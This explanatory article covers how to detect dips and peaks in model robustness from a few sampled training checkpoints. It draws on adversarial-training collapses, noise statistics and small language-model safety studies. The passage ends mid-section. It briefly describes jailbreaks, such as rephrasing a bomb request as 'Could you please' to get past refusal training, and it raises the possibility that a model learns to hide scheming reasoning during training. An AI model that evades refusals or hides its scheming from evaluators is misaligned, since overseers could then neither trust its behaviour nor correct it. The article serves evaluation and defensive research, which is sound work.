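# Detecting non-monotonic effects of safety training from a few sampled checkpoints

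## What a reversal in robustness is, and the two ways to get it wrong

Safety training is any training meant to make an AI model refuse harmful requests, resist attack or behave honestly. It usually comes late, after the model has learned language and general skills, and it works like the rest of training. In each training step, an algorithm runs the model on a batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in a direction that would have improved its answers. A run can last thousands of steps, and developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which an evaluator can load and test like any finished model.

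Robustness here means how well a model keeps its intended behaviour under attack or pressure. It sometimes rises and then falls as safety training continues, or falls and then recovers, even though more training should improve it or at worst stop helping. A reversal is a change of direction like this that is larger than noise explains. Evaluators usually test only a handful of checkpoints, so they can miss a reversal that happened between two of them. They can also report one that never happened.

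Suppose a company trains a chatbot for 4,000 steps to refuse to write phishing emails. An outside evaluator gets the checkpoints from steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, so the sampling gap, the number of steps between two tested checkpoints, is 1,000. The evaluator sends each checkpoint the same 200 requests for a phishing email, each with a pretext, such as needing the text for a staff course or a novel. A second AI model judges which answers contain a usable email. At step 1,000, 80 of the 200 attempts work, which is an attack success rate of 40%. The rate falls to 30%, 22% and 18% at the later checkpoints. A lower rate means the chatbot is more robust, so on this evidence robustness rose throughout.

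An attack success rate depends as much on the test as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which changes with the choice of harmful requests, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack. An attacker who keeps the best of ten tries at each request will score higher than one who gets a single try against the same model. Comparing a series of checkpoints therefore requires using the same prompts, attack, judge and number of tries for all of them. An evaluator who changes judges halfway through may well find a bend in the curve at that point.

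The four numbers also come from a single training run. Training is partly random, and a starting number called the seed determines the random choices. In the experiments behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs differed only in the seed, which set the initial values of some of the trained weights and the order of the training data. Scores still varied between runs about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

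### The shapes that matter

A curve is monotonic if it only rises or only falls, and non-monotonic if it changes direction. Safety training can produce monotonic improvement. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to recover when an attacker plants harmful reasoning at the start of its chain of thought. In tests of checkpoints saved during training, safety under this attack rose to near-perfect within the first few hundred updates.

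The simplest non-monotonic shape is a peak followed by a decline. The best checkpoint is then in the middle of the run, and a developer who ships the last one ships a worse model than one saved earlier. The decline can be slow or abrupt. Both kinds occur in adversarial training, in which a model (traditionally an image classifier) learns from inputs that an attack has altered to fool it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes "robust overfitting", a gradual loss of accuracy under attack, from "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden drop to nearly zero. In one run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robustness fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, which is one pass through the training data. A sudden collapse deserves its own category because the checkpoint just before it shows so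 little sign of it.

The remaining shape is a dip followed by a recovery. It is the easiest to miss, since both ends of the curve look fine.

### Missing a reversal

If the chatbot's attack success rate had jumped to 60% at step 2,200 and fallen back below 30% by step 2,700, the evaluator's four numbers would have been exactly the same.

Something similar happened in research on continual learning, where a neural network learns one task after another and researchers check how much it forgets. Researchers usually tested the network at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested it after every training update instead. Accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began, then partly recovered before the next scheduled test. They named this the stability gap and suggested that researchers had missed it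 because of when they tested.

They also varied the testing interval. On a benchmark that splits a set of images into 20 tasks, the usual end-of-task measure gave an average accuracy of 32.9%. The lowest accuracy that the network fell to on earlier tasks, averaged over those tasks, came out as follows:

| Updates between tests | Lowest accuracy found on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
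| 100 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |

Some of this trend would appear whatever the network did, because the lowest of many noisy readings tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. But the dips themselves are not in doubt, since they appear in averages over five seeds and on four benchmarks.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that learn by trial and error to balance a pole. They tested the agents every 15 steps early in each new task and repeated the experiment with 50 seeds. All four learning algorithms lost much of their earlier skill after at least one change of task and then regained some or all of it, even though the agents kept practising the old tasks. Pusch and colleagues also blended the weights of the end-of-task checkpoints in varying proportions. For two of the four algorithms, the blends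 performed about as well as the checkpoints, although performance had fallen sharply during training between those checkpoints. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on the checkpoints before and after a dip to reconstruct it.

Neither experiment involved safety training, so it is an inference that refusal would behave like an old task. If it does, a dip could still matter after the model appears to recover, because the recovery may not be real. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for developers, raises this worry in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The paper is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Signs of scheming could spike partway through training and then disappear because the model has learned to hide the relevant reasoning. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain how likely this is. Charnock, Williams and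 colleagues (2026) take up the argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and propose that independent evaluators test intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one.

### Inventing a reversal

Now suppose instead that the chatbot's safety training does nothing after step 1,000, so the true attack success rate is 20% at all four checkpoints. Random variation in how the model words its answers still moves each score, with a standard error of up to 2.8 points for 200 prompts. The evaluator might record 20%, 17.5%, 22% and 19%. If they took these differences as real, they would conclude that robustness improved, worsened and improved again, and they could easily come up with an explanation.

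How often will this happen? If true robustness is flat, and the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next and equally large at each, then every ordering of the scores is equally likely. With k checkpoints there are k! orderings (k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Leaving exact ties aside, only two of them are monotonic, the one that rises all the way and the one that falls all the way. So

P(scores look monotonic) = 2 / k!

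| Checkpoints tested | Possible orderings | Chance of looking monotonic | Chance of looking non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 3 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 12 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 60 | 98.3% |
| 6 | 720 | 1 in 360 | 99.7% |

Four checkpoints from a run in which nothing happens will look non-monotonic 11 times in 12.

The formula does not depend on the size of the noise. Using 20,000 prompts instead of 200 makes the noise ten times smaller, but the scores still come out in random order. A change of direction is therefore not evidence of a reversal unless it is large compared with the noise.

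Real improvement makes false reversals less likely, but they remain common. Suppose true robustness rises between neighbouring checkpoints by twice the standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is normally distributed. Each neighbouring pair still comes out in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Four checkpoints contain three such pairs, so a bit more than one run in five looks non-monotonic.

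Testing more checkpoints reduces the chance of missing a reversal but also produces more false ones. If robustness stays flat throughout a run, noise alone gives any checkpoint with a neighbour on both sides a two-in-three chance of being a local peak or dip, so 20 tested checkpoints will show 12 of them on average.

Epidemiologists face the opposite risk of seeing a trend where there is only noise. *The Effect of Uncertainty in Exposure Estimation on the Exposure-Response Relation* examines how often leukaemia risk would rise steadily across four levels of exposure to the chemical butadiene by chance alone. The exposure groups were unequal, so the simple formula did not apply, and the researchers simulated up to a million sets of 81 cases. With equal noise, the probability would be 1 in 24. A steady rise over four points is therefore modest evidence of a real effect, since chance alone nearly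 always produces some mix of rises and falls.

Testing on more prompts cannot remove checkpoint noise, the random movement of the score as the weights shift from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on one science test ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training for small language models. Such noise makes it hard to interpret a result like the one in *SafeBranch* (2026), where safety dips at step 70 and peaks at step 90. That result comes from one seed and 32 tasks, so a single task changes the score by about three percentage points.

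### Training steps as doses

Toxicologists have argued about curves of this kind for years. They give groups of animals different doses of a substance and test whether harm grows steadily with dose. The effects of some substances, especially those that act on hormones, may change direction as the dose rises. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, defines non-monotonicity as a change of sign in the slope "at some point along the range of doses examined". It adds that the definition doesn't specify how to establish such a change from data, and that chance can affect the conclusion because most studies use few dose groups.

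Safety training closely resembles a dose-response study in animals. The training step corresponds to the dose, each tested checkpoint to a dose group (the animals that receive one dose), and the model before safety training to the untreated control. The simulations in *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates*, which follow the pattern of the US National Toxicology Program's rodent cancer studies, use a control and three dose groups with 50 animals in each. That gives four points on the curve, as many as the chatbot's evaluator had.

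Checkpoints differ from dose groups in several ways, most seriously in what counts as a separate observation. Each animal in a dose study is a separate subject, and each group contains different animals, but checkpoints from one run are repeated measurements of a single subject. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. The 3,000-step checkpoint is trained from the 2,000-step checkpoint, so a researcher can't assign their treatments independently, and the unit is the whole run. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements as separate subjects. *How experimental biology and ecology can support evidence-based decision-making in conservation* gives the example of sampling the same fish at several levels of stress. This mistake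 inflates the apparent sample size and produces false positives.

The 2/k! calculation assumes independent noise, but weights carry over from one checkpoint to the next, and some of the noise may carry over with them. In the extreme case, robustness drifts at random, and each move starts from where the last one ended. Four checkpoints then involve three moves, each equally likely to go up or down, and all three go in the same direction one time in four. Pure drift therefore looks non-monotonic three times in four, which is less often than the 11 in 12 for independent noise but still high. Drift is also harder to identify, because it is a real change in the weights and a retest will confirm it. Only further runs with other seeds can show whether the training method contributed to the change.

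In another respect, evaluators are much better off than toxicologists, who can't retest animals that died in a study and need a new study to add a dose group. An evaluator can test a stored checkpoint repeatedly to measure how much its score varies when the model stays the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one checkpoint of the open model OLMo 3 twice on the same prompts and settings, and got unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in one run and 3.9% in the other. An evaluator who suspects a reversal can also test more checkpoints along the curve, provided the developer kept them. Giving evaluators access need not take much work, since developers can serve intermediate checkpoints through the same kind of interface as released models while training continues, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

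Finally, a dose is an amount of one substance, but training steps can differ from one another. The data mix and the learning rate may both change during a run. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so a thousand steps at a low rate can be a much smaller "dose" than a thousand at a high one. OLMo 3 is trained in separate stages with different objectives. Developers also intervene when something goes wrong, and Apollo Research describes them adding new training data partway through, or returning to an earlier point and branching from it. A drop in robustness at step 3,000 may therefore be caused by a change of data at step 2,900, and an evaluator needs the developer's training log to find out.

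## Fast adversarial training: a collapse that falls between saved checkpoints

The clearest examples of an abrupt reversal come from image classifiers, for which researchers first developed adversarial training. These classifiers are small enough to train in minutes or hours, so researchers can repeat a run with many seeds and test the model every few training steps.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The attacker may change every pixel a little, typically by up to 8 on a scale of 255, and looks for the change that makes the classifier most wrong. Adversarial training repeats this search at every step. Formally, it seeks the weights θ that solve

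min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the limit on the size of that change, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less computation than projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM calculates the gradient g, which shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel in that direction by the full budget in one step. PGD takes several smaller steps of size α, recalculating the gradient after each step and trimming any change that exceeds the budget.

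FGSM: δ = ε × sign(g)

PGD: δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g), −ε, ε), repeated

FGSM's single big step works well only if the loss rises fairly steadily across the whole budget. PGD can correct its direction between steps, but it must compute a new gradient for each one. In *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), training took 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 with seven-step PGD. Researchers keep returning to "fast" adversarial training because it saves this time, even though it is prone to sudden failure.

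### Robust only against the training attack

Wong and colleagues used the simplest form of FGSM training to train a classifier that labelled 85% of ordinary images correctly but 0% of images altered by a strong PGD attack. Stopping the run in time left 39% accuracy on the attacked images, so the model had been robust earlier in training. They named the sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. In their main experiments, they avoided it by starting each FGSM attack from a random point, and the final model had 44% robustness. The collapse returned when the attack's step size was too large.

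Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define the collapse as the point where accuracy under the training attack suddenly rises while accuracy under a stronger attack suddenly falls. They also mapped the classifier's decisions along the direction in which FGSM moves an image. After the collapse, a small move in that direction fooled the classifier, but the full move did not. FGSM always makes the full move, so training never corrects the mistakes that smaller moves cause.

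This is also why the training loss doesn't reveal the collapse. The loss is the model's average error on FGSM-altered images, and once FGSM stops working, those images are easy to classify. Chao Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compares the current weights with a running average of earlier weights, which was still robust, by moving from the average to the current weights in small steps. After the collapse, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along this path. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the whole path, so nothing in the training objective pushes the weights back toward the robust average.

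Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a model learns to react to a hidden trigger in its input. *SORA* (2026) reviews many attempted fixes, including random noise, extra penalties in the loss and adjustable step sizes.

### A collapse and recovery within a few batches

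As a simple safeguard, Wong and colleagues suggested attacking one batch with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stopping training if robustness has suddenly dropped. Later in 2020, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, by Li, Jana and colleagues, showed that one test per epoch can miss a collapse altogether.

They trained classifiers for 30 epochs using FGSM with random starting points. In tests once per epoch, one run appeared robust throughout, while another collapsed at around epoch 26 and never recovered. They then tested both runs every 10 batches over the last five epochs and found that the first run had also collapsed, but had regained its robustness within a few batches. An epoch is about 390 batches, so testing once per epoch will usually miss a dip that short.

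This changed the explanation of why random starting points help. They make collapses rarer and also let the model recover from them, because some random starts still lead FGSM to a working attack. Eventually, though, they stop helping. When Li and colleagues tried 100-epoch runs with 25 seeds and a different learning-rate schedule, every run collapsed before epoch 70.

As a remedy, they tested robustness every 20 batches and switched briefly to PGD training whenever it fell by more than 10 percentage points. To check whether a rescued model was really robust again, they attacked it in four different ways just after a recovery. It scored between 39% and 41% on all four, so in this case at least, the recovery was genuine and the model hadn't merely learned to pass one test.

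The main comparison shows only one run of each kind, so we can't tell from it how often a healthy-looking run includes a collapse. The paper's experiments with PGD rescue show several more dips and recoveries.

### The collapse at finer intervals

Pan's study is the most detailed record of a lasting collapse. It retrains a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs, following the protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods. With three seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Pan measured robustness with PGD-10, which takes ten steps, and looked at the event at several intervals:

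| Interval between tests | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| One epoch | Robustness falls from 45% to 0.5% between two tests, with no reliable warning |
| 100 batches | Robustness falls from 44% to 11% between two neighbouring checkpoints |
| 50 batches | A warning sign develops over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall |
| 25 batches | The fall itself takes 75 batches |

If a batch holds 128 images, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, an epoch here is about 380 batches. The fall then takes a fifth of an epoch, and even the warning lasts less than one epoch.

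The warning sign is the angle between the direction in which FGSM changes an image and the direction that PGD finds. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 before robustness fell, so FGSM was already becoming less effective at attacking the model. Tests run once per epoch give no comparable warning. Pan applied two standard statistics for detecting an approaching tipping point to the benchmark's per-epoch records, and they gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses. A 15-point gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is no better as a warning, because healthy runs have such gaps too.

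Meanwhile, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80% within the same 100 batches. Once FGSM no longer produces difficult images, the model is in effect training on ordinary ones, and it gets better at them. A developer who watched only the loss and accuracy on ordinary images would think the run was going well.

Images failed at more varied times than the average suggests. Of the images that the model initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. The first to fail tended to be those that the model had classified by the narrowest margin, and images failed in a similar order in a run with another seed (rank correlation 0.48). Pan tried using the fragile images as an early alarm, but they gave no earlier warning than the overall average.

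Developers often keep a running average of the weights alongside the current ones. In Pan's run, the average stayed 44% to 46% robust while the current weights collapsed. In 11 benchmark runs where the current weights collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never in the other seven. An evaluator therefore needs to know which set of weights a checkpoint contains. If the developer plans to release the average, the evaluator should test the average, but that test reveals little about what happened to the current weights during training.

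Adding frequent tests inside the training program changed which seeds collapsed, because the tests altered the sequence of random numbers. Testing saved checkpoints in a separate program avoids this.

### How a weak attack hides the reversal

All of these measurements depend on PGD-10. Pan also tested the collapsing model with PGD-3, which takes three steps of size 2, and robustness appeared to rise to 86%.

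The reason is gradient masking. Both attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change, but after the collapse the loss around many images is nearly flat, so the gradient gives little guidance. A three-step attack stalls in this flat region, while a longer one can cross it and reach the errors beyond. The PGD-3 score is therefore high because the errors are hard to find in three steps, even though they still exist. An evaluator who tested every checkpoint of the run with PGD-3 would get a smooth curve that hides the collapse.

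PGD-10 is not always strong enough either. Pan developed a new training method with a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops well below its best so far. Without the safeguard, two of four runs collapsed. In one of them, PGD-10 robustness on the 1,000 images held out for monitoring still stood at 59% at the end of training. Stronger tests on a separate set of images gave a very different picture, shown here beside the run with the same seed and the safeguard on:

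| Test | With safeguard | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 80.6% | 92.6% |
| PGD with 50 steps | 54.4% | 25.6% |
| AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks | 50.4% | 7.6% |

Depending on the test, the collapsed model is more robust than the other, about half as robust, or hardly robust at all. Pan concludes that this model had in effect memorised the monitoring set, so part of the gap between 59% and the lower scores comes from the change of images. But the last two rows use the same test images and differ only in the attack.

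Using a weak attack is worse than leaving a wide gap between checkpoints in one respect, because a weak attack may miss a lasting collapse at every checkpoint. A strong attack reveals such a collapse at any later checkpoint, even if the evaluator can't tell whether it took 75 batches or ten epochs.

### Robust overfitting: a slow decline

PGD training largely avoids the sudden collapse, but robustness can still peak and then decline more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end. They found the same pattern, called robust overfitting, on three other image datasets. It also occurred when they lowered the learning rate gradually, so the abrupt cut alone doesn't explain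 it.

In robust overfitting, the model learns its training images too closely, so its robustness on those images keeps improving while its robustness on new ones declines. It appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images that the model hasn't trained on. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected on the training images themselves by using a stronger attack.

Sparse checkpoints can catch this decline because it lasts so long. With one checkpoint every 20 epochs, an evaluator would have five from the declining part of Rice and colleagues' run. They would probably miss the brief peak and so underestimate the loss. The held-out set needn't be huge either. In another of their runs, choosing the best checkpoint with only 1,000 held-out images gave 53.1% robustness on the test set, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint overall. The size of the decline depends on how much the attacker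 may change each pixel, though. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a much weaker effect when the limit is 2 instead of 8.

Noise can easily look like such a decline, as one of Rice and colleagues' experiments shows. They added extra images with machine-made labels to the training data. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robustness and the last five epochs averaged 52.9%, a gap of 6.9 points, close to the 8.2 points in the original run. But robustness swung widely from epoch to epoch even late in training, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over those last five epochs. Rice and colleagues attributed most of the gap to these swings rather than to overfitting.

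### What carries over to language models

The specific mechanism may be rare in language models, because much safety training uses example answers or rewards and involves no gradient attack that could stop working. Developers who do use such attacks usually start from a pretrained model, which seems to help prevent the collapse. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found no catastrophic overfitting when they fine-tuned a pretrained image model with FGSM at the usual budget of 8, whereas a model trained from scratch ended with almost no robustness. When they trained only the final layer, the pretrained model stayed stable even at a budget of 32. However, their pretrained model was already robust to attack, unlike a language model fresh from pretraining.

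*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) is the closest parallel. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the researchers altered the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Their attacks normally took ten steps, but training with a one-step version made the model about as robust, with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness. That is mildly reassuring, but results for a finished model can't rule out a collapse and recovery during training. There is also no reason to expect a dip in a language model to last 75 batches. The full training runs in this study took only 360 to 780 steps, about one or two epochs of the image experiments.

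The wider problem, robustness only to the attacks seen in training, occurs in language models. Xhonneux and colleagues examined a chatbot that other researchers had trained against adversarial prompts. It refused to explain how to build a bomb when the request began "Tell me", but complied when it began "Could you please". It also refused to tell a story if the user said "Tell me a story". The training prompts were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. An evaluator whose test prompts were all commands would have found it very robust. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives similar evidence. Changes in the training attack clearly predicted attack success rates when the test used the same attack, but for some models they didn't when the test used a different attack.

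Frequent testing also takes far more computation with text. A PGD-10 test on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient calculations. GCG, a common attack that searches for a string of text to add to a prompt, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues limited their tests to 40 prompts to save computation. Testing a 780-step run every 10 steps on 40 prompts would take hundreds of millions of evaluations, and each prompt would still change the score by 2.5 percentage points.

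A faster attack could allow more frequent tests. Across variants of one model, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between losses under their fast attack and under GCG. But FGSM also agreed fairly well with PGD until shortly before the collapse. An evaluator who relies on a fast attack should still run a strong one at some of the same checkpoints, particularly where results under the fast attack suddenly improve.

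## Small language-model studies that report a dip or a peak

The image experiments used 25 seeds and tested the model every ten batches. Safety-training studies of language models rarely have that much data. They often report one run, a handful of checkpoints, and results on a few dozen or a few hundred prompts. Several recent studies report a dip or a peak from data this limited. Whether the dip or peak is meaningful depends first on how small a change the test could have detected.

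If a model's true attack success rate is p and an evaluator makes n independent attempts, the measured rate has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The difference between two checkpoints' scores is noisier than either score. If both scores have the same standard error, the difference has a standard error √2 times as large. By convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which happens by chance about one time in 20.

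| Attempts per checkpoint | Standard error at 20% | Standard error at 50% | Smallest significant difference near 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 points | 8.8 points | 19.6 points |
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 750 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

### A dip of one task in 32

The model in *SafeBranch* plans household chores for a simulated robot, such as wiping a dusty fan without leaving it switched on. The researchers tested each checkpoint on 32 tasks and counted a safe success when the model finished the task without causing a hazard or leaving one behind. They trained one version only on pairs of safe and unsafe actions, and its published rates correspond to these counts:

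| Step | Tasks finished | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 1 |
| 50 | 21 | 6 |
| 70 | 19 | 5 |
| 90 | 21 | 8 |
| 140 | 19 | 6 |
| 210 | 19 | 6 |

The dip at step 70 is a difference of one task out of 32, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is about 9 points near a rate of 50%, and still 6 to 8 points at the rates from step 50 onwards.

Every checkpoint faced the same tasks, so two checkpoints can be compared more sharply by looking only at the tasks whose outcome changed between them. If the difference is pure chance, each change is equally likely to be for better or for worse. The probability that all the changes go in the same direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, for six changes and 6% for five. A difference between two checkpoints therefore has to be at least six tasks to be significant at the 5% level. The dip is one task deep and the rise from there to the peak at step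 90 is three tasks, so neither is significant. Only the early improvement, from one safe success to eight, could be.

The peak may also reflect selection, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its score on these 32 tasks and then reported the same score as their result. From step 50 onwards, the model averaged 6.2 safe successes. If its true rate had been flat at that level, the best of five independent scores would have averaged nearly 9. Reusing the same tasks makes the scores more alike, which lowers that figure a bit, so a peak of 8 is about what selection alone would produce.

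The paper contains one reversal that is clearly larger than this noise, but it is in ability. A version trained only to imitate safe actions finished 19 tasks at step 30, 3 at step 60 and 9 at step 90. A fall from 19 to 3 would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time, whichever tasks were finished at each step. In one example, a model trained this way kept putting a peach on a plate and never declared the task finished.

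The main version, which combined the two kinds of training, had 9 safe successes in 32 tasks at step 30 but only 1 in 29 at step 150. Chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time, or somewhat more often given that step 30 was the best of seven checkpoints. However, the model also finished fewer tasks. Of the tasks it finished, 9 of 19 were safe at step 30 and 1 of 9 at step 150, a drop that chance would produce about one time in ten. It therefore isn't clear that the model became less careful as well as less capable.

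### A rise that needs 1,270 responses

Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer. At each iteration, their method, ESPG, creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did better. It also penalises movement away from the original weights and gives the model a written safety policy during training. In one exploratory run, they left the policy out. The share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model classified as unsafe rose from 18.3% at iteration 10 to 21.4% at iteration 20, then fell to 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3% at iterations 30, 40 and 50.

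Robustness therefore seems to dip at iteration 20 and then recover to better than its starting level. Latif and colleagues don't state how many responses these rates are based on, but the number needed is easy to calculate. The first rise is 3.1 points, and it reaches significance when

n = 1.96² × (0.183 × 0.817 + 0.214 × 0.786) / 0.031² ≈ 1,270

independent responses per checkpoint. Even that is a minimum. If the true rise is 3.1 points, a test of this size has only an even chance of finding it significant, and an 80% chance requires about 2,600 responses. The overall improvement from 18.3% to 16.3% would need about 2,750.

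This is a realistic number. For their main results, Latif and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts from every model. Their 95% intervals for the differences between models were about ±2 points, so a 3.1-point rise would have been detectable.

They chose eight responses after a discouraging experience with one. They had tested four models twice on the same 200 prompts with the same recorded settings. The models were the original, one trained with the plain version of their method (no penalty for moving away from the original weights), one trained with ESPG, and one trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the numbers of unsafe responses:

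| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 20 |
| Plain version | 25 | 25 |
| ESPG | 11 | 18 |
| GRPO | 20 | 11 |

The second column uses a majority vote over five gradings of each response. The GRPO checkpoint's unsafe rate fell from 10% to 5.5%, although its weights had not changed. This drop was larger than the apparent dip in the exploratory run, and it moved the model from second-worst to best. In the larger test, the GRPO model was not detectably safer than the original.

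The three main runs also have a reported peak, with the highest average reward on 40 validation prompts at iteration 150. For GRPO, the averages taken every 50 iterations were 0.845, 0.878, 0.906, 0.897, 0.895 and 0.817. Rewards during training had a standard deviation of about 0.33, and if the validation rewards varied as much, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. With errors that large, the GRPO run alone is not enough to distinguish the peak from the checkpoints next to it, and even the drop at the end is uncertain. The agreement between runs is better evidence, since three independent runs with flat curves would all peak at the same one of six checkpoints only 1 time in 36. But these runs shared their validation prompts and seed number, and two of them also shared their training prompts.

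### Where the noise comes from

Latif and colleagues' second run used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Responses to the same prompt can still differ, because the computer adds numbers in a slightly different order depending on which requests it processes together. The tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the responses diverge from there. At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs, and those that differed typically shared only their first 400 to 500 characters. Setting the temperature to zero, the usual way to request greedy decoding, therefore doesn't remove response noise.

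Response noise and prompt noise behave differently. Suppose each prompt has its own probability p of producing an unsafe response, and the evaluator collects K responses to it. As Latif and colleagues set out,

variance of a prompt's average score = variance of p between prompts + (average of p(1 − p)) / K

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. Suppose 200 requests for phishing emails have an overall success rate of 20%. If each request works 20% of the time, sampling eight responses to each instead of one is as informative as sampling 1,600 separate requests, and it reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to 1.0. If 40 requests always work and 160 never do, the extra responses add no information, and the standard error for requests of this kind in general stays at 2.8 points. Eight responses to one prompt are somewhat like eight pups from one litter, which toxicologists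 count as a single unit.

Variation between prompts matters less for finding a reversal, though. If an evaluator gives every checkpoint the same prompts, mostly the same ones will be difficult each time, so much of the variation cancels out when comparing scores. Response noise doesn't cancel, so extra responses per prompt are more useful for detecting a bend in the curve than for estimating its level. A wide range of prompts still matters, because a reversal may affect only some kinds of request.

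The judge adds little random noise if it stays the same. When Latif and colleagues had one model grade the saved responses five times, it was unanimous on 98.7% of them. Changing the judge matters much more. On one shared set of responses, three judges from different model families or sizes marked about 23%, 16% and 11% as unsafe. They ranked checkpoints similarly overall, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but not always. For three OLMo 3 models, each judge picked a different one as the most unsafe:

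| Model | Haiku | GPT | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning on general tasks | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Heineman and colleagues measure checkpoint noise as the standard deviation of a score over the final checkpoints of a run, divided by the average score. They measure signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise indicates how well a benchmark distinguishes between models.

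For a reversal, the relevant signal is the depth of the dip or the height of the peak. The final checkpoints may be a poor guide to the noise, because developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. An evaluator can instead use a stretch in the middle where the score has levelled off, and subtract the part that comes from the test itself:

checkpoint variance = observed variance between checkpoints − variance when retesting one checkpoint

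If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across checkpoints and 1.5 points across retests of a single checkpoint, checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²), or 2 points, which any test for a reversal has to account for.

### Testing every ten steps

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor and tested it often enough to show checkpoint noise directly. The monitor reads each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to allow it, ask for clarification or stop it. During the first 250 steps of reinforcement learning, they tested it every 10 steps on 750 episodes. They measured utility (the share of safe episodes that the monitor left alone) and attack success rate (here, the share of unsafe episodes that it failed to stop in time).

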